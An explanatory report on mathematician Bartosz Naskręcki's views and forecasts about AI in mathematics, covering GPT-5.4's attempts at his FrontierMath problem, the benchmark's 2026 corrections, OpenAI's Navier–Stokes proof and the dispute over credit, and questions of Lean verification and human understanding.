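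Three of the failed runs ended with an estimate extrapolated from small cases. All three estimates were between 6.4% and 6.8% too high, so requiring an exact large number ruled them out. Two other runs gave the answer zero, because GPT-5.4 wrongly concluded from the vanishing of one part of the sum that there was nothing to count. In the remaining six runs the model submitted a program to compute the answer, and one of these programs was right. The model called that program's result "our best guess", partly because it had not been able to run the program at full size. Its stated confidence was equally low in the runs that failed, so it did not help identify the correct answer.

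The document's statistics are less reliable than its step-by-step comparison. Naskręcki's scoring rule gives one point for a completed step and half a point for a partial one. Under this rule, the failed runs in the table average 2.9 out of 7, but the document gives 2.2. It also states that the runs that submitted programs scored 5.7 times as high as the others. Recalculated from the steps, the five failed runs with programs average 4.2 and the five runs without programs average 1.6, a ratio of about 2.6. This difference does not show that programming helped, since a model that has worked out more of a problem also has more to program.

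The document also concludes that runs did better when they pursued a few strategies thoroughly than when they tried many superficially. Its own table of strategies suggests the opposite. The three weakest runs, which it says tried many strategies superficially, used one or two each, while the successful run and the best failed run each used three.

Naskręcki drew a more cautious conclusion from the runs in a post on X, reproduced in Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, an article on an investor's website. He wrote that a critical insight appearing in only one run "shows how fragile the reasoning of LLMs still is" (large language models, such as GPT-5.4). A single solution might therefore show the limit of what a model can do, rather than what it can do every time. But he also expected such "early birds" to signal a large improvement in the next models, and he described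 the solution itself as good mathematics.

### Whether OpenAI could see the problem

Epoch AI has not said whether Naskręcki's problem is one of the 20 held-out problems. Garry's List says it is, but gives no source. Going by the numbers alone, the chance that it was held out is 20 in 48, or about 42%. OpenAI may therefore have had both the problem and its solution when it trained GPT-5.4.

The results suggest that the model had not memorized the answer. If it had, it would probably have given the right number more than once in eleven runs, and would probably not have given three estimates that were more than 6% too high. The results are weaker evidence against subtler help, such as training on similar problems.

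The overall Tier 4 scores give no sign that access helped OpenAI either. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of those OpenAI could see. On Tiers 1–3 it did worse on the held-out problems, solving 42% of them and 52% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

Even if a problem is held back from OpenAI, a model may still find published work that helps solve it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a different Tier 4 problem, also for the first time, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* confirms that the rules allow models to look up papers, so this was legitimate.

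### Tier 4 after the corrections of June 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After human checks, it released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4 it corrected twelve problems and removed seven, leaving 43, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tiers 1–3 it corrected 123 and removed five, leaving 295. Scores from before and after 12 June are therefore not directly comparable.

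Epoch AI's changelog gives only these totals, so it is unclear whether Naskręcki's problem changed or is still in the set. His original answer was probably correct, because GPT-5.4 arrived at the same very large number, which would be extremely unlikely if his solution contained an error.

Scores on the corrected version are much higher than the March scores. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on Tiers 1–3 in Epoch AI's tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic does not have OpenAI's access to the problems, so a model can score this high without that access.

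In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 97.6% on Tier 4, and called the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. That score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. If Naskręcki's problem is still among the 41, the model almost certainly solved it.

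## What has Naskręcki said about AI and mathematics, and how have the forecasts fared?

In the summer of 2025, Naskręcki predicted that AI would solve most of FrontierMath's hardest problems within two to three years, and it did so in less than a year. His claims about what AI cannot do are harder to test, because they depend on what counts as understanding or as a new concept.

### The "very advanced calculator"

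After GPT-5.4 solved his problem in March 2026, some of the press presented Naskręcki as a converted sceptic. NDTV reported that for years he had thought such tasks were beyond AI, which he had described as "a very advanced calculator". The earliest traceable source for that remark is an AMU press text, rather than an interview, dated 29 July 2025 on Research in Poland. In it, Naskręcki also said that AI "does not understand deep mathematics" and that machines could not replace the skills of Polish mathematicians.

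The remark was not unusual for its time. That same month, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the result shocked mathematicians but did not necessarily mean that AI would make progress in research, because olympiad problems have known answers.

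Naskręcki was not a long-standing sceptic. He had won a grant for AI-driven mathematical research in 2024, and a description of his research plans, online by February 2025, shows that he thought AI was very likely to have a profound effect (Naskręcki, in *Eksperymentalne wsparcie tworzenia nowej matematyki z wykorzystaniem metod generatywnych i uczenia maszynowego*). His view of AI's understanding did change. By March 2026 he was describing GPT-5.4 as a tool that understood his idea as well as the top experts in the field.

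### The forecasts of summer 2025

In an interview with Science in Poland, which Polskie Radio summarized on 21 August 2025, Naskręcki predicted that AI would "saturate" Tier 4 of FrontierMath in two to three years, meaning it would answer most of the problems correctly. The best score was still 39.6% in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Το GPT‑5.5 είναι εδώ!* (2026), the Greek version of its GPT-5.5 announcement. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June.

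Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark that month do not change the verdict. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 private problems. Subtracting all twelve corrected problems from that count still leaves at least 28 of the original 48, a majority.

The forecast was therefore too cautious by more than a year, but others were further off. The AMU press text from July 2025 reported that Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, expected AI to take many years to solve the problems. Igor Pak of UCLA thought some might take up to 50 years.

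In the same interview, Naskręcki said that AI was brilliant at combining existing knowledge but "cannot create new concepts". By the least demanding definition, a new concept is an approach that nobody had tried on a problem, and AI has found such approaches. In May 2026, Physics World described a language model's solution to a Paul Erdős problem that people had tried and failed to solve for 60 years. Mathematicians had started from Erdős's own framing, which used probability theory. The model used a different approach, and its solution took less than a page.

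A stricter definition requires a new mathematical notion that leads to further results. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) presents an AI system built to find such notions. It derives conjectures from data and uses attempts at proof to decide which to keep. Its creators acknowledge that it may be impossible to define what makes a mathematical idea interesting, especially a new one. This makes it hard to agree on whether a machine has met the stricter definition.

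The third and most demanding definition is a new theory. In August 2026 Henry Bradford argued in a letter, reproduced in AInauten's *Surprising AI breakthroughs raise soul-searching questions for mathematicians*, that AI's recent breakthroughs were clever recombinations of existing ideas rather than truly novel theory. Naskręcki had said almost exactly the same thing a year earlier. Naskręcki's claim was therefore false under the first definition but still defensible under the third.

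His example of a task that required new concepts was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. He said that "no current model" would find a proof. This was literally correct, since the models of 2025 did not find one, but AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, about 15 months after the interview. Either AI contributed a new concept, or people supplied it, or the proof did not need one. The example still supports the limit that Naskręcki drew only if people supplied the concept.

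### The *Nature Physics* comment and "move 37"

In October 2025 Naskręcki and Ken Ono published a comment in *Nature Physics*. According to Adam Mickiewicz University's *Mathematical discoveries in the age of artificial intelligence*, they discuss how AI can automate proofs and also support mathematicians' creativity, and they emphasize that academic mathematicians have a role in shaping the responsible use of AI in research. This view of AI is more favourable than the one in the calculator remark, made about three months earlier.

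Naskręcki wrote in the abstract for a talk in Warsaw on 4 February 2026 that AI models are overcoming one barrier after another in advanced deduction but "still fail completely" in some types of reasoning (Naskręcki (2026), in *Mathematical discovery in the age of AI*).

A month later, he called GPT-5.4's solution of his problem "my personal move 37". The phrase refers to a move that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake and later admired. Naskręcki also wrote that "my singularity has just happened". The word usually means a point beyond which AI progress cannot be predicted or controlled, but he was describing a change in his own work. According to Garry's List, GPT-5.4 had also found a counterexample to another of his ideas that day, which he thought would have taken him months to find.

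In a later post he wrote that current models still could not answer a "huge pool" of questions, but that progress had far exceeded his expectations from the previous year. He had expected a large improvement from the next models. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored only 1.6 percentage points higher on Tier 4 than GPT-5.4 Pro, and the large improvement came in June.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

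On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the motion of fluids. The problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof constructs a fluid that starts at rest and develops a singularity even though the only external force on it is smooth.

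The main difficulty was keeping the force smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to build singularities by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution. The force for each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The terms in the equations become very large but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

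The next day, at the Economic Forum in Karpacz, Poland, Naskręcki called the result an absolute breakthrough because it showed that mathematicians now had a tool for the hardest problems they could imagine (Nauka w Polsce). His claim went further than the evidence at the time. OpenAI had started its agents on all the open Millennium problems and had announced a solution to only one, although it moved agents away from the others partway through. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later makes his judgement look much better.

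In a second interview, Nauka w Polsce's *Dr Naskręcki* (2026), he said that a year earlier he had bet colleagues that the problem would be solved around July 2026. OpenAI's agents found the proof on 5 September, so he was about two months off. The only evidence for the bet is his own later account. By that account, he bet that someone would solve the problem, not that AI would do so alone, so the bet does not contradict what he said in 2025 about the limits of AI.

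He was also not alone in giving that date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that a solution would come within a year to a year and a half, according to a prediction-market page titled *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*. That period ended in July 2026.

Naskręcki described the proof as a victory for people working with machines. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once and reached the solution 88 hours after the first ones started. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, moved agents to the most promising one and passed useful ideas between groups. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, one of the researchers, Dan Roberts, compared this role to a bumblebee's.

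Naskręcki also said that training alone had cost $15 million. OpenAI's announcement gives no cost. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computation had cost several million dollars, though that figure may cover only running the agents.

### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had announced related results 12 hours before OpenAI. They had worked together for about a year with several AI models, including OpenAI's. Their main result concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The company acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an external force.

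The main disagreement is over whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's work with OpenAI's models helped the company. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from it. OpenAI denies that they saw the work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster and Bubeck also give different accounts of their private conversations, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

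Naskręcki acknowledged that he did not know all the details. He had looked at the solutions and found that they overlapped but were not identical, and he pointed out that research groups often reach similar ideas independently. The similarity is weak evidence of borrowing, because both teams relied heavily on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also traces OpenAI's strategy to Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The society celebrated the achievement but objected that most mathematicians cannot use the model behind it.

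Naskręcki expected the Clay Institute to need many weeks to decide whom to recognize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### What a Lean proof leaves for people to check

OpenAI published its proof in two forms, a 160-page document for human readers and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Naskręcki argued that reviewers no longer have to search a long proof for gaps and need only check that the theorem is stated correctly, because the proof is then valid if the code compiles.

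The argument is sound, but checking the statement can take considerable work. If the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes theorem had left out the condition that the force must be smooth, the computer would have accepted a proof of an easier theorem, and its output would not have revealed the mistake. Reviewers must also read the definitions behind each term in the statement and confirm that the code adds no assumptions.

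A valid proof may still be very hard to understand. Lean had verified Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof by 22 August, yet Buckmaster described the first version that a language model produced as "the most horrendous I have ever read". Naskręcki likewise conceded that human understanding of OpenAI's proof was weak and that mathematicians might spend years studying it. He then asked whether people need to understand mathematics to use it, or even need to develop it themselves, and left both questions open.

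Two days earlier, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists had accepted in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They said the race between AI companies to solve famous problems harms mathematics. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes an earlier version of this view to the mathematician William Thurston, who held that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, not merely on producing formal arguments.

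Naskręcki agrees with much of the declaration. He said that OpenAI wanted the publicity and did not particularly care about developing mathematics. But the medallists treat understanding as the purpose of mathematics, while he considers it an open question whether understanding is necessary. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that the medallists also criticized the companies for putting speed before verification. That criticism does not fit the Navier–Stokes proof well, since Lean had checked the proof before OpenAI announced it.

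### Mathematicians, schools and risk

Naskręcki's view of what AI will leave for mathematicians to do has changed. In 2025 he thought their last domain would be "new, crazy mathematical ideas", inspired by experiences that AI lacks, such as taking a walk or seeing a play. He still thought a scientific career made sense, but not one spent adding details to existing theories.

By June 2026 he accepted that AI could also propose hypotheses. In slides for a Warsaw talk, he argued that it could not reliably judge whether a proposal was new, important and correct, and that people should keep "understanding, control, and the choice of direction" (Naskręcki (2026), in *Will AI replace our minds?*). Lean has since taken over much of checking correctness, which leaves novelty and importance to be judged.

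In September he said that the role of mathematicians was far from over and that they should now work intensively on hard problems with the new tools. He added that some of his colleagues were beginning to think that mathematics done entirely without AI would soon make no sense. He also predicted a flood of AI proofs, which had already begun by then. According to Quanta Magazine, language models had been producing results in many areas of mathematics since the start of the summer.

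Naskręcki wants to abandon what he calls the Prussian model of school, which he says trained obedient soldiers. He argues that if AI takes over routine tasks, schools should teach people to think independently and take risks. In his June slides, he advises students to try a problem for three to five minutes before using AI, and then to ask for a hint instead of a solution.

In one of his examples, a student is asked to count the rectangles in an 8 × 8 grid and answers 64, the number of cells. The AI asks only how many vertical lines bound the eight columns. There are nine, and any two can form the left and right sides of a rectangle, which gives 36 choices. The horizontal lines also give 36 choices, so there are 36 × 36 = 1296 rectangles. The student must then count the rectangles in a 2 × 3 grid alone and explain the method without the AI conversation.

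Naskręcki came closest to a statement about AI risk in a talk on 16 September 2026, which WP Tech reported in *Sztuczna inteligencja a matematycy. Czy grozi nam ponura przyszłość?* (2026). He warned that scientists might start hiding their work from AI to keep it from finishing their research for them, and might even communicate less with one another.

In his most pessimistic scenario, AI systems solve problems, publish the proofs and review them without people. As the number of mathematicians falls, nobody notices when the results become wrong, for instance when an AI mistakes a passage of Homer's *Odyssey* for an equation. Lean would reject such a crude error. The scenario is more plausible if AI systems stop using formal checks, or if they prove theorems whose statements no longer mean what people think.

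He presented this as a possibility for the future of mathematics, not a forecast. He has made no prominent statement about wider dangers such as the misuse of AI or the loss of human control over it. In May 2026 he spoke to AI Safety Poland, a community that works to reduce the risks of AI, but the talk's abstract is the same as the one for his February talk and does not mention those dangers (Naskręcki (2026), in *Mathematical discovery in the age of AI*).

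### Appearances in OpenAI's material

OpenAI used Naskręcki's work as an example when it announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. He had the model build an algebraic-geometry app from a single prompt in 11 minutes. The app draws two quadratic surfaces, marks the curve where they meet and converts that curve into the standard equation of an elliptic curve.

The surfaces u² − v² = 9 and u² − w² = 16, for example, meet in a curve that contains the point (5, 4, 3). A change of coordinates turns this curve into y² = x(x − 9)(x − 16), the curve from Naskręcki's thesis. He later added exact coefficients that he could reuse in further work. He considered the main advance to be that AI could now help build custom mathematical tools that had previously required specialized software.

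Naskręcki also appeared in a promotional video for GPT-5.6. He must have had early access to GPT-5.5, because OpenAI published his example on the day it released the model. The company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners but did not name him among them in its announcement. There is no public evidence on whether OpenAI paid him for either appearance. It did fund FrontierMath, so its money probably covered any fee he received for his problem.

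The app is useful evidence of what GPT-5.5 could do, since Naskręcki is an expert on this kind of calculation. It is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds, because OpenAI had a strong incentive to choose a good example. His praise of OpenAI's models deserves some caution for the same reason, but he has also criticized the company's motives and published a detailed account of GPT-5.4's ten failures on his problem.
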